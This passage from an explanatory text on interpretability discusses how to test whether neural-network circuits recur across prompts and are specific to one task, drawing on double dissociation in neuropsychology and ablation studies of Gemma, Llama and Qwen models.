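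Groups of neurons may recur even where single neurons do not. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. In one example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 but replaced the activity of the units group with its activity on 261 + 512. The model answered 573 instead of 578, so only the last digit changed. Across their addition problems, swapping a group's activity in Llama 3 8B produced exactly the intended change in 33 to 68.5 per cent of cases, depending on the digit. They see this as evidence of structured computation beyond heuristics. The two accounts are compatible if the digit groups are built from narrow heuristic rules, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristic and exact computations may coexist in one model. However,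 the groups are not sparse, since in Llama 3 8B they include about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer examined.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) reports that arithmetic neurons recur across problem formats. The study searched for them separately in symbolic sums, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set common to all three. When Llama-3-8B solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format and failed it in another, copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. But the shared neurons help to write the answer, so copying their activity from a correct run partly supplies it. The result is therefore stronger evidence of where the answer is than of how the model computes it. The study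 also ranked neurons by their average effect over 100 problems in each format, so the same set could appear in all three even if the neurons implement narrow rules and each sum uses a different few of them.

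## Specificity: whether the parts belong to one task

A consistency score covers a single task, so it cannot show whether the same parts serve other tasks. Specificity is the degree to which a circuit matters for its own task and not for others, so measuring it requires comparing tasks.

Calling a highly specific circuit "unique" to its task is ambiguous, because the word can mean that no other task uses the circuit or that the task has no other circuit. Specificity concerns only the first meaning. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a paper on what brain damage can reveal about the structure of the mind, calls this dedication (does this region serve this function and no other?) and distinguishes it from localisation (does this function depend on this region and no other?). An experiment on rats shows how a function can be localised in a region that is not dedicated to it. In 1930 Karl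 Lashley reported that rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after injury to one region of the cortex, the area striata. They lost the habit of running a maze after injury to that region or any other of the same size. Brightness discrimination therefore depended on one region, but that region also served the maze. Similarly, a model might have several circuits for one task, and all of them would be specific if no other task used them.

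### Three ways to compare tasks

The simplest comparison is to list the parts that two circuits share. Suppose that task 2 in the invented model has the circuit $\{a,b,h,i\}$. It shares $a$ and $b$ with task 1's circuit, $\{a,b,c,d\}$, out of six distinct parts in total, so the Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, not far above the 0.27 expected from random circuits of this size. As with reuse, the baseline rises when circuits draw mostly on one type of part. Two circuits that each consisted of 22 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLP blocks would have to share at least 18, an overlap of 0.69, even if their tasks had nothing in common.

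Overlap also gives every part the same weight. Two circuits of ten parts each could share nine, for an overlap of 0.82, while the tenth part in each did everything that distinguishes the tasks. Conversely, a small overlap can contain the parts that matter most.

Ablation gets around this problem. Li and Subramani ablate each task's circuit in turn and measure the model's accuracy on all the tasks. Let $\mathrm{loss}_A(B)$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they ablate task $B$'s circuit. With $n$ tasks, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

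$$\text{gap}_A = \mathrm{loss}_A(A) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\mathrm{loss}_A(B).$$

A gap near zero means that accuracy on task $A$ falls about as much when other tasks' circuits are removed as when its own is removed. In the invented model, removing task 1's circuit lowers accuracy on task 1 from 0.90 to 0.20, a loss of 0.70. Suppose that removing task 2's circuit lowers it to 0.25, a loss of 0.65, so the gap is 0.05. Task 1's circuit still has a necessity of 0.67, but it is hardly specific. Most of the loss presumably comes from removing $a$ and $b$, which both tasks require.

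The formula covers what other circuits do to task 1 and leaves out what task 1's circuit does to other tasks. These can differ. Suppose that the search for task 2's circuit had returned $\{g,h,i,j\}$, missing $a$ and $b$ because they gave the same output on the clean and corrupted prompts. Removing that set might cost task 1 only 0.10, for a gap of 0.60, although removing $\{a,b,c,d\}$ would still ruin task 2. It is safer to report the whole grid of circuits and tasks, which Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, part of an online guide to evaluating interpretability claims, calls a dissociation matrix. If the intact model scores 0.80 on task 2, the grid for the original two circuits might look like this:

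| Circuit removed | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b,c,d\}$ (task 1) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| $\{a,b,h,i\}$ (task 2) | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Every loss here is large, whereas specific circuits would produce large losses only on the diagonal. The specificity gap compares losses within a column, which makes sense because they all concern the same task. Comparing losses within a row is riskier because tasks differ in how well the intact model does them and how easily damage disrupts them.

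A third approach, cross-task sufficiency, keeps task 1's circuit running, ablates everything else and tests the model on task 2. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C3* counts a circuit as specific if it scores at least twice as high on its own task as on an unrelated task, or if it scores no better than chance on the unrelated task. The factor of two is a convention, and the guide illustrates it only with hypothetical figures. Ratios are also meaningless when a score is zero or negative, as one of Rai and colleagues' cross-task scores was. Reporting both scores, or the difference between them, avoids this problem.

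Cross-task sufficiency and cross-ablation can give different results for the same circuit. Without $h$ and $i$, the circuit $\{a,b,c,d\}$ would probably fail at task 2. If it scored 0.12 where guessing scores 0.10, its faithfulness on task 2 would be $(0.12-0.10)/(0.80-0.10) = 0.03$, compared with 0.94 on task 1. By this measure it is almost perfectly specific, yet its specificity gap is only 0.05. Both results are correct, because the circuit contains much of what task 2 requires but not all of it. A circuit made up mostly of general-purpose parts can therefore pass the sufficiency version of the test by omitting one part that the other task requires. The sufficiency version does detect a circuit that includes too much, like the one Rai and colleagues found on a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding, which could do both.

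The procedure is the same as in a transfer test, where the researcher hopes the circuit will succeed on the new prompts. Success supports the claim about the circuit if the two sets of prompts count as one task, and weakens it otherwise.

### What can distort the gap

A small gap may only mean that both ablations reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. If guessing gives 0.10 on task 1, no ablation is likely to lower accuracy by more than 0.80. Removing task 2's circuit already lowers it by 0.65, so the gap could hardly have exceeded 0.15, however much $c$ and $d$ contribute.

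Real tasks can leave even less room for accuracy to fall. Gemma 2 2B Instruct, one of the models Li and Subramani studied, evaluates logical expressions correctly 57 per cent of the time. The answer is always "true" or "false", so a damaged model that chose between them at random would score about 50 per cent and lose only 7 points. Its accuracy could fall further if it began to answer with some other word, but that would show that it had lost the answer format, which is a different ability from evaluating the expression.

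Smaller ablations can reveal differences that the accuracy floor hides in larger ones. Li and Subramani also divide each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to each circuit, then ablate these sets separately. In the invented model, this would mean removing only $c$ and $d$. If that left accuracy at 0.30 on task 1 and 0.79 on task 2, then $c$ and $d$ would be specific to task 1, and the floor would have hidden this in the larger ablation. If it left task 1 at 0.85, and removing a random pair of parts did the same, there would be no evidence that any part of the circuit was specific to task 1. A continuous measure such as the logit difference also helps, because it can keep falling after accuracy has reached its floor.

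Circuit size can also affect the gap. A task circuit contains whichever parts recur often enough, so some tasks have larger circuits than others, and removing a large circuit tends to damage every task. Even without any specificity, the gap could therefore be positive for a task with a large circuit and negative for a task with a small one. One could correct for this by subtracting from each loss the loss caused by removing the same number of randomly chosen parts.

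Comparison with a random set can't test specificity, although Mechanistic Validity describes it as the most common specificity control in the field. Hans-Lukas Teuber, a neuropsychologist quoted by Davies, suggested in 1955 that any large brain lesion might have one effect that depends on its location and another that depends on its size. A control matched for size removes the effect of size, but the effect of location can still be the same for every task. Suppose removing $\{e,f,g,j\}$, a random set outside both circuits, leaves task 1 at 0.80. Compared with this control, *task 2's* circuit has a necessity for task 1 of $(0.80-0.25)/0.90 = 0.61$. If having a larger effect than a random set were enough, task 2's circuit would count as specific to task 1.

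The choice of comparison tasks affects the result at least as much as any of this. Suppose removing a task's own circuit lowers its performance by 0.70, and we compare this with the effect of removing the circuits of five other tasks. If removing the circuit of one closely related task also lowers performance by 0.70 and removing the other four has no effect, the average loss is 0.14 and the gap is 0.56. This looks like strong specificity, but the two related tasks may well use the same circuit, which would be apparent from the individual losses but not from their average.

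Mechanistic Validity calls for at least one control task with a different computational structure, and suggests the task of choosing a later year as a control for indirect object identification (IOI). A distant control like this is useful for finding parts that every task needs. But it is a weak test of whether a circuit is specific to indirect objects, because a circuit that handles names of any sort could pass it. A closer control would use the same sentences and ask for, say, the name that came first. If a circuit mattered equally for both tasks, "handles names" would describe it better than "identifies indirect objects". A control can also be so close that it is the same task in different words. Using several controls, some close and some distant, seems more informative than using any single one.

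### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced this problem long before researchers ablated language models. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination. Even if the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch, the temporal lobes may not be specifically visual. Teuber pointed out that vision might be more vulnerable than touch, so that any damage to a shared system would impair vision first. He wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could discriminate by sight but not by touch. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation.

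Davies gives an example from research on memory. In the dominant model of the 1960s, information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted this model, because after brain surgery he could not commit new events to long-term memory but could still repeat a string of digits. Another patient, KF, did not fit it, because he could repeat only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. Psychologists moved towards a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through short-term memory.

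A single shared system can produce a pattern that looks like a double dissociation. Davies explains a refinement by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice that applies directly to circuits. Suppose an intact model scores 0.90 on each of two tasks. Removing a small circuit lowers the score to 0.85 on task 1 and 0.60 on task 2. Removing a large circuit lowers it to 0.10 on task 1 and 0.30 on task 2. The small circuit's removal harms task 2 more and the large circuit's removal harms task 1 more, so each circuit may appear to belong to a different task. But because removing the large circuit does more harm to both tasks, a single general resource could explain all four scores, if performance on task 1 holds up under moderate damage and then collapses while performance on task 2 declines steadily.

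The results exclude this explanation only if they cross over within each task, so that performance on task 1 is lower after one lesion and performance on task 2 is lower after the other. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, a paper on visual perception, gives a short proof. Suppose that performance on both tasks depends on a single resource and never falls when there is more of it. If performance on task 1 is better after lesion X than after lesion Y, more of the resource must have survived lesion X. If performance on task 2 is better after lesion Y, more must have survived lesion Y, which contradicts the first result. With two tasks and two circuits, this crossover is equivalent to a positive specificity gap for both tasks. In the example with the small and large circuits, task 2 would have a gap of $0.30 - 0.60 = -0.30$.

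A crossover excludes a single resource, but it does not establish separate mechanisms. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, showed this with a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit, built from two AND gates, two OR gates and three inverters. When its control signal is on, the circuit repeats its input. When the signal is off, it ignores new input and keeps producing the last value. Chater and Ganis cut its wires and damaged its gates one at a time. Five lesions abolished only the repeating, nine abolished only the holding, and 16 abolished both. Both tasks use both halves of the circuit, one of which controls the input while the other stores it, but a neuropsychologist might wrongly infer from these results that each task has its own module. The dissociation arises because a gate can fail in several ways (its output might stick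 at 0 or at 1, for instance), and these failures affect the two tasks very differently.

Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, adds several everyday cases. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. They digest both foods with the same system, apart from some small chemical difference. Similarly, both of the invented model's tasks have a positive gap of 0.05 although they depend mainly on the same two parts. In another of Chater's cases, people normally write on a blackboard and pick fruit with the same hand. If they injure it, they can pick fruit with the other hand but cannot write, so the injured hand looks specific to writing. Language models often compensate for lost components, and they may do so better on some tasks than on others. If tasks 1 and 2 both used $d$, but only task 2 had a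 backup for it, removing $d$ would damage only task 1 and make $d$ look specific to it.

The type of damage can determine which dissociation appears. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, damaged a small network trained to name animals and artefacts. Adding noise to its connections impaired the naming of animals more, while cutting connections impaired both about equally. When they trained the network on a different set of items, cutting connections impaired the naming of artefacts more. In a second network, trained on sequences of routine actions, nearly all types of damage had equivalent effects. We can't know in advance whether the type of damage will matter in a language model, so it makes sense to repeat a cross-ablation experiment with a second type of ablation, as Li and Subramani did.

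Some dissociations arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, damaged a network with only one mechanism and obtained apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who tries many lesions and reports the most striking pair will find an apparent double dissociation. Circuit studies are less prone to this if they settle on the circuits before measuring the damage and measure it on new prompts. Li and Subramani, for instance, test the ablations on 200 prompts per task that they did not use to find the circuits.

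A dissociation can be real and reliable and still reflect an arbitrary division into tasks. In a passage quoted by Davies, Shallice imagines two patients with blind spots in different places. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and the other has the opposite problem. It would be odd to conclude that the brain has separate systems for 9 and 15 degrees. Similarly, if a researcher studying the arithmetic neurons of Llama3-8B treated subtractions with results between 150 and 180 as one task and those with results between 300 and 330 as another, the neurons for each range might be highly specific, but they would be doing the same kind of work.

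Despite such cases, Davies still counts double dissociations as evidence. Like other data, they make some explanations more plausible than their rivals, but we can never deduce an explanation from them. The same seems true of a positive specificity gap. It reduces the likelihood that the circuit consists only of general-purpose parts, but it doesn't establish what the circuit does.

### Components and background conditions

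Philosophers of science similarly distinguish the components of a mechanism from the background conditions it needs. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a power line, which is not part of any particular manufacturing process even though cutting it stops a factory. The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted in Baumgartner and Casini (2025), holds that a good explanation of a mechanism describes "all and only" the relevant components. If so, an account of how a model does IOI should leave out parts that are only background conditions, however much damage removing them would do.

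Removing a part is not enough to tell components from background conditions. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, combine three kinds of experiment, which they illustrate with a worm that backs away when something touches its head. To find out whether a certain neuron is a component of this mechanism, a researcher can:

- silence the neuron, touch the head and see whether the worm still backs away;
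- stimulate the neuron directly and see whether the worm backs away without a touch;
- touch the head and record whether the neuron's activity changes as the worm responds.

The activity in the different experiments also has to match. If a touch makes the neuron fire in bursts, a researcher who makes the worm turn by driving the neuron with a steady train of pulses has proved little. When all the results agree, the neuron lies on the causal path from touch to movement, and Craver and colleagues accept this as sufficient evidence that it is a component. They do not require such agreement, although Mechanistic Validity presents an earlier version of the test as a requirement. If silencing the neuron changes the behaviour but the recording shows no change in the neuron, they regard the neuron's status as undecided.

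Language models allow similar experiments. Recording and patching filter out the simplest kind of background condition, a part that the model needs but whose output never changes. They would not filter out GPT-2 small's first MLP block, even if it serves a general purpose, because its output varies with the prompt and affects the answer.

None of the three experiments involves a second task. Craver and colleagues define every mechanism relative to one phenomenon, and observe that there is no such thing as the mechanism of the worm, so the same neuron can be a component of several mechanisms. Low specificity is a reason to suspect that a part is only a background condition, but it does not prove it. Whether a shared part can help explain a task is a separate question. High specificity does not prove that a part is more than a background condition, since a power line in a factory might supply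 only one machine and still be a background condition for its work.

The philosopher James Woodward mainly uses "causal specificity" to mean that many different settings of a cause lead to many different settings of its effect. A volume knob is specific to loudness in this sense, unlike a power switch. An attention head that copies a selected name into the output gives fine control over the answer, but it may do so in every task that involves copying, so it could be causally specific without being specific to any one task. Woodward also discusses an ideal in which a cause has only one effect, which is much closer to specificity as a criterion for circuits.

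### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. In a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the processor could still start three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one game in some cases and two in others.

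A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong does very well on most of the criteria. It is necessary for the game, whereas 45 per cent of all transistors can be removed without affecting any game. The processor is deterministic, so removing the transistor should stop the game every time it is started in the same way. The effect is also as specific as it can be among three games, since the other two still run. Jonas and Kording nevertheless call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple devices such as adders and none of them is specialised for a game. Presumably Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that relies on a certain operation the transistor helps to perform, and a fourth game might rely on it too.

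The result depends partly on the choice of tasks. No part of the processor corresponds to a game, so comparing games cannot reveal what a part does. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, perhaps by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation. That experiment might correctly identify the transistors in an adder as specific to addition. The same problem could arise with a language model. Suppose an attention head detects repeated names, and only the IOI prompts in a study repeat a name. The head would be specific to IOI in that study, but "detects repeated names" would describe it better and would predict its effects on tasks outside the study.

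The Donkey Kong transistor fails only the sufficiency test, since a single transistor cannot run a game. A researcher could try to fix this by adding the 1,560 transistors that every game needs, but the larger circuit would no longer be specific. The same conflict arises for circuits in language models, because the general-purpose parts that let a circuit work alone also reduce its specificity gap. A reasonable solution is to test the whole circuit for sufficiency and to test for specificity only the parts it does not share with other tasks' circuits.

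Each of the four criteria can fail while the other three hold. However, if removing a circuit does not damage performance on its own task, its specificity gap normally cannot be positive, so only cross-task sufficiency can show that the circuit is specific. The cases in the table are idealised.

| Fails only | Case | Why it fails | Why it passes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | One of two duplicate mechanisms for task 1 | The duplicate keeps the task going when the circuit is gone | It performs task 1 alone, uses the same parts on every prompt and cannot perform other tasks |
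| Sufficiency | $\{c,d\}$, if task 1 always needs these parts and no other task does | It cannot work without the general-purpose parts $a$ and $b$ | Removing it breaks task 1 and nothing else, and both parts recur on every prompt |
| Consistency | A large set of narrow rules, each of which applies to a few prompts | Two prompts seldom use the same rules | The whole set performs task 1 alone, and removing it breaks task 1 and nothing else |
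| Specificity | $\{a,b,c,d\}$ in the invented model | Removing task 2's circuit does almost as much damage to task 1, for a gap of 0.05 | Its necessity is 0.67, its faithfulness is 0.94, and the average overlap between prompts is 0.51, against 0.27 by chance |

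## Both criteria measured in five language models

Li and Subramani measured both consistency and specificity in five language models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Circuits made of whole components recurred from prompt to prompt but mattered about as much for other tasks as for their own. Circuits made of single neurons showed the opposite pattern. The cause is less certain, because component circuits take up a far larger share of the model than neuron circuits, and removing that much may ruin every task regardless of what the removed parts do.

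### Tasks, models and units

The five models are Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. For each task, Li and Subramani found circuits on 1,000 prompts and tested the ablations on 200 others. The table lists the six tasks and how clean prompts were corrupted for each.

| Task | What the model has to do | What the corruption changes |
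|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two two-digit numbers | The numbers |
| Boolean logic | Evaluate an expression such as "true and (false or true)" | One "true" or "false" |
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | The roles of the two names |
| CopyColors | Read an object's colour, then pick that colour from lettered options | The order of the options |
| ARC Easy | Answer an easier multiple-choice science question | The order of the options |
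| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder one | The order of the options |

The prompts for the last four tasks come from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, who hold that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. By that standard, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks are more alike than you would expect from their names, because their corrupted prompts only reorder the options. The question comes before the options, so the model's computation while reading it is the same in both prompts and adds nothing to any part's attribution score. The parts with high scores are those that carry the position or letter of the right answer, so an ARC circuit found this way may have more to do with choosing a letter than with science.

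The models have between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3-4B), and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. At $K=10\%$, a single-prompt circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 24 components if it is built from components, or about 24,000 neurons if it is built from neurons. Neuron circuits contain no attention heads, so removing one leaves all the heads running. This limits what can be learned from neuron circuits about IOI, which depends heavily on heads in GPT-2 small.

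### Components recur and neurons are specific

The main results use $K=10\%$ and $P=50\%$, with circuits from both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP).

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For components, ablating another task's circuit does nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. Li and Subramani attribute this to overlap between the circuits. In the Gemma 2 models, any two tasks' EAP-IG circuits had a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.62. The circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical, so ablating one is the same experiment as ablating the other, even though the two tasks have no obvious computation in common. Some of this overlap is inevitable, because the Gemma circuits consist almost entirely of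 MLP blocks (93.5 per cent in one model and 98.5 per cent in the other) and there are only 26 such blocks.

Neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. This exception is reassuring because the ARC tasks differ only in difficulty, so their circuits should be similar. RelP's component circuits for the three multiple-choice tasks were also fairly similar, overlapping by 0.46 to 0.86, as expected if these circuits are mainly involved in choosing a letter.

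Although neuron reuse is low, 4 per cent of a 24,000-neuron circuit is still close to a thousand neurons, whereas random circuits of this size would have practically none that recur in half of 1,000 prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG task circuit for addition contains about 850 neurons and the one for CopyColors about 6,900. The cross-ablation experiment removes these recurring neurons and leaves the other 96 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit intact. The neurons that proved specific are therefore the recurring ones, which make up only a small part of what the attribution method selects for any one prompt.

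That may partly reflect the choice of $K$. No one has shown that a model needs 24,000 neurons to add two numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues found that about 1.5 per cent of the neurons per layer were enough in the later blocks of Llama3-8B. If most of the neurons in a prompt's top tenth contribute little, it doesn't matter that they fail to recur. Measuring how much of the total effect on the answer comes from the recurring neurons, rather than what share of the selected neurons they make up, would help to settle this.

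An earlier version of Li and Subramani's paper, which set the output of ablated parts to zero, lists the losses for each task. Its averages are somewhat different, with a gap of about 22 points for neurons under either method. Much of this gap comes from addition, where the neuron gap averaged 82 points under EAP-IG and 78 under RelP. Excluding addition lowers the average to between 10 and 11 points for the other five tasks. For Boolean logic and IOI, the gap was between −3 and 2. Neuron circuits were extremely specific for addition, moderately specific for some other tasks, and not detectably specific for Boolean logic or IOI.

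Removing the EAP-IG circuit for addition, roughly 800 to 1,400 neurons depending on the model, lowered addition scores by 76 to 100 points. Removing another task's circuit lowered them by 5 to 21 points on average. The addition circuit contained about 0.4 per cent of a model's MLP neurons and was consistent enough to recur in half of the prompts. The general conclusion that neurons offer specificity without consistency fits addition less well than it fits the averages.

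### The circuit depends on the method

With both EAP-IG and RelP, components recur more than neurons and are less specific, but the two methods select different components. Their circuits for the same task overlap by only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. It would therefore be easier to guess a circuit's method than its task from its list of components. In nearly every combination of model and task, EAP-IG's component circuits lie earliest in the network and RelP's lie latest.

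Méloux and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they obtained many different circuits for one task in GPT-2 small by varying the details of the search, including the type of intervention and the way they aggregated scores. Here, high overlap between tasks may arise because the model uses the same parts for every task, or because the method gives high scores to the same parts whatever the task. Under RelP, the average overlap between tasks is about 0.38 at $P=50\%$ and almost zero at $P=100\%$. Under EAP-IG, it stays well above zero at every threshold. Whether the most consistent components appear to be shared across tasks or separate for each task therefore depends on the method.

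Cross-ablation is less prone to this weakness because it tests how removing parts affects the model. But it only tests the sets of parts that the method identifies. A poor method could miss the parts that are specific to a task, and cross-ablation would then correctly show that the parts it did find are not task-specific.

### Necessity without enough blocks for a control

Li and Subramani also tested whether the circuits mattered for their own tasks. Component circuits found with RelP had a necessity of only 0.11, which weakens the specificity result for RelP because it is unclear whether they count as circuits. In the paper's earlier version, necessity was clearly positive for addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks, but low for both component and neuron circuits on Boolean logic and IOI. The component circuits for these two tasks still had high reuse, so high consistency did not guarantee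 that a circuit mattered.

A circuit can score low even when removing it is harmful, because removing the control may be just as harmful. Li and Subramani observed this when they followed OLMo-2-1B through its training. The model has only 272 components, and removing a few at random lowers its accuracy considerably. On CopyColors, near the end of training, ablating the task circuit at $K=30\%$ cut accuracy from 93–98 per cent to 28–30 per cent, while ablating a matched control cut it to 38–63 per cent. At $K=10\%$, ablating the control reduced accuracy as much as ablating the circuit.

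A high necessity score for addition in Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma 2 2B is no evidence that the circuit contains the right MLP blocks. A matched control is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all drawn from outside it. But the EAP-IG circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B and about 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, which leaves none for the control in Llama and about two in Gemma. Removing every MLP block will naturally do more damage than removing a set that contains none.

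Necessity also changed during OLMo's training in a way that reuse did not predict. The $K=30\%$ circuit for IOI had a necessity of 50 to 70 per cent from early in training until the last stage, when the model trained on a smaller, curated set of texts. After that stage, its necessity was 9 to 13 per cent. The result comes from one small model and is difficult to interpret because the random control was unstable, but it suggests that a component-level circuit can seem essential at one checkpoint and dispensable at another.

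### What belongs to all tasks and what belongs to one

Li and Subramani separately ablated the shared and exclusive parts of each pair of component circuits to find out where any task-specific computation might happen. Removing the shared parts did the most damage. For every task except addition, removing the parts exclusive to that task generally harmed it no more than removing a random set of the same size and type.

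This is better evidence against specific components than the gap itself, because accuracy stays further from its floor while the shared parts are running. But for five of the six tasks, no difference appeared. Li and Subramani suggest that the exclusive parts may be noise from the attribution method, or may be relevant to the task but unable to support it on their own. The second possibility is hard to rule out. Other components may also take over when the exclusive parts are removed, as happened when Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's name movers. In the Gemma models, the circuits are nearly the same for every task, so the exclusive sets are very small and leave little to test.

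Addition may be an exception because its answer comes from a wide range of possibilities that the prompt does not supply. In the other five tasks, the model selects a name or a letter from the prompt, or chooses between "true" and "false". Nikankin and colleagues found arithmetic neurons in the later MLP blocks of a related model, and an addition circuit that includes every block will include those too. However, the shortage of MLP blocks also affects this comparison. A control drawn from outside the addition circuit cannot match the circuit's exclusive MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, so the exception might instead reflect the type of part removed.

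Li and Subramani then looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, in which 17 components, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, belonged to all six EAP-IG task circuits. Some of the 14 MLP blocks could be there by chance, but six circuits that each took 22 of the model's 28 MLP blocks at random would share only six or seven on average.

The three heads differ in where they attend. The head in layer 4 is the attention sink described earlier, which attends mostly to the start of the text. The head in layer 15 gives 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than in 99.9 per cent of the model's heads. On addition problems, 34 per cent of its attention goes to the digits. In Boolean logic, 47 per cent goes to the words "true" and "false", and in IOI, 47 per cent goes to the names. The head in layer 9 divides its attention between the start of the text and the body of the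 prompt, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer letters more than about 90 per cent of heads do.

So a component shared by every task may be idle on all of them or useful on each. The head in layer 15 seems to be a general mechanism for finding the words that matter. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on 16 prompts per task and on the head's attention from the final position, which doesn't show what the head writes into the residual stream. The 14 MLP blocks, which make up most of the core, have no attention patterns to inspect.

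### Learned features

One possible solution is to choose better units. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a component contains thousands of possible signals. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits from learned features rather than attention heads or neurons, because people can interpret the features more easily. Li and Subramani followed this method in Gemma 2 2B.

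On IOI, the features that recurred seemed to encode the sentence template, and ablating them did not lower accuracy. The features that represent "Mary" or "John" vary with the names in the prompt, so a threshold on how often a feature recurs will tend to discard the features for the name the model has to select.

This failure differs from the one for addition neurons, where the recurring set was small but essential. It also means that more interpretable units will not automatically produce a better task circuit. Mueller and colleagues reached a compatible result when they looked for the directions in a model that carry a particular variable. Learned features did no better than ordinary neurons, and a method trained with knowledge of the variable did best. The IOI features might still form a consistent mechanism when described by role (the feature for whichever name is correct), which a count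 of recurring features cannot detect. That description would need to be tested across prompts.

### When every circuit destroys the task

Component circuits contain many MLP blocks, and removing MLP blocks badly harms a model's performance. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments on the language model Mistral. In the first, removing four MLP layers lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam benchmark from over 60 per cent to under 30 per cent, where random guessing scores 25, while removing up to 12 attention layers left it above 60 per cent. In the second, removing eight MLP layers lowered average accuracy across several tasks from 70 to 53 per cent, so the damage depends on which layers are removed and which tests are used. The second experiment removed the layers that changed their input least, whereas a circuit consists of the parts with the highest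 attribution scores. Gemma 2 2B's circuits typically include more than 20 of its 26 MLP blocks.

The detailed losses in the earlier version of Li and Subramani's paper show how much this affects the specificity gap. The table gives the accuracy each model lost on addition when addition's own component circuit was zeroed, and the average it lost when another task's circuit was zeroed.

| Model | EAP-IG, $K=1\%$ | EAP-IG, $K=10\%$ | RelP, $K=1\%$ | RelP, $K=10\%$ |
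|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 71 / 1 | 71 / 71 | 76 / 6 | 76 / 57 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 92 / 3 | 99 / 99 | 86 / 0 | 94 / 57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 100 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 98 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 17 | 98 / 88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 0 | 98 / 98 |

With EAP-IG circuits at $K=10\%$, the gap for addition is zero in all five models because every circuit, whichever task it came from, leaves the model unable to add, so none could have scored higher than the others. CopyColors has nearly the same problem. Accuracy fell by 70 to 74 points with its own circuit and by 70 to 72 points with the others, and the largest possible drop, from near 100 per cent to guessing among four options, is about 75 points.

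The result for addition depends strongly on circuit size. With RelP at $K=1\%$, ablating the addition circuit, which has only a few components, removes most or all of the model's ability to add, while ablating other tasks' circuits barely affects it. At $K=10\%$, the addition circuit still has this effect, but the other circuits are now large enough to do similar damage.

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis for five values of $K$, from 1 to 30 per cent, which should help with this problem. In the current version too, the addition circuit is specific in most models at $K=1\%$. From $K=5\%$ upwards, component circuits mostly show little specificity, apart from some in the Gemma models. The sweep therefore confirms that the result holds for larger circuits, but these are also the most exposed to the floor. Even the smallest setting does not always avoid it. In the earlier version, the EAP-IG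 circuit for a single prompt at $K=1\%$ already contained about seven components in Llama-3.2-3B and 12 in Qwen3-4B, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the table shows the effect on addition.

The sweep also does not vindicate components in general. On several tasks, the smallest circuits did little damage to anything, so their gaps were near zero. Boolean logic and IOI showed no reliable specificity at any circuit size. The floor convincingly explains the missing gap for addition and partly explains it for the multiple-choice tasks, but the other two tasks remain unresolved.

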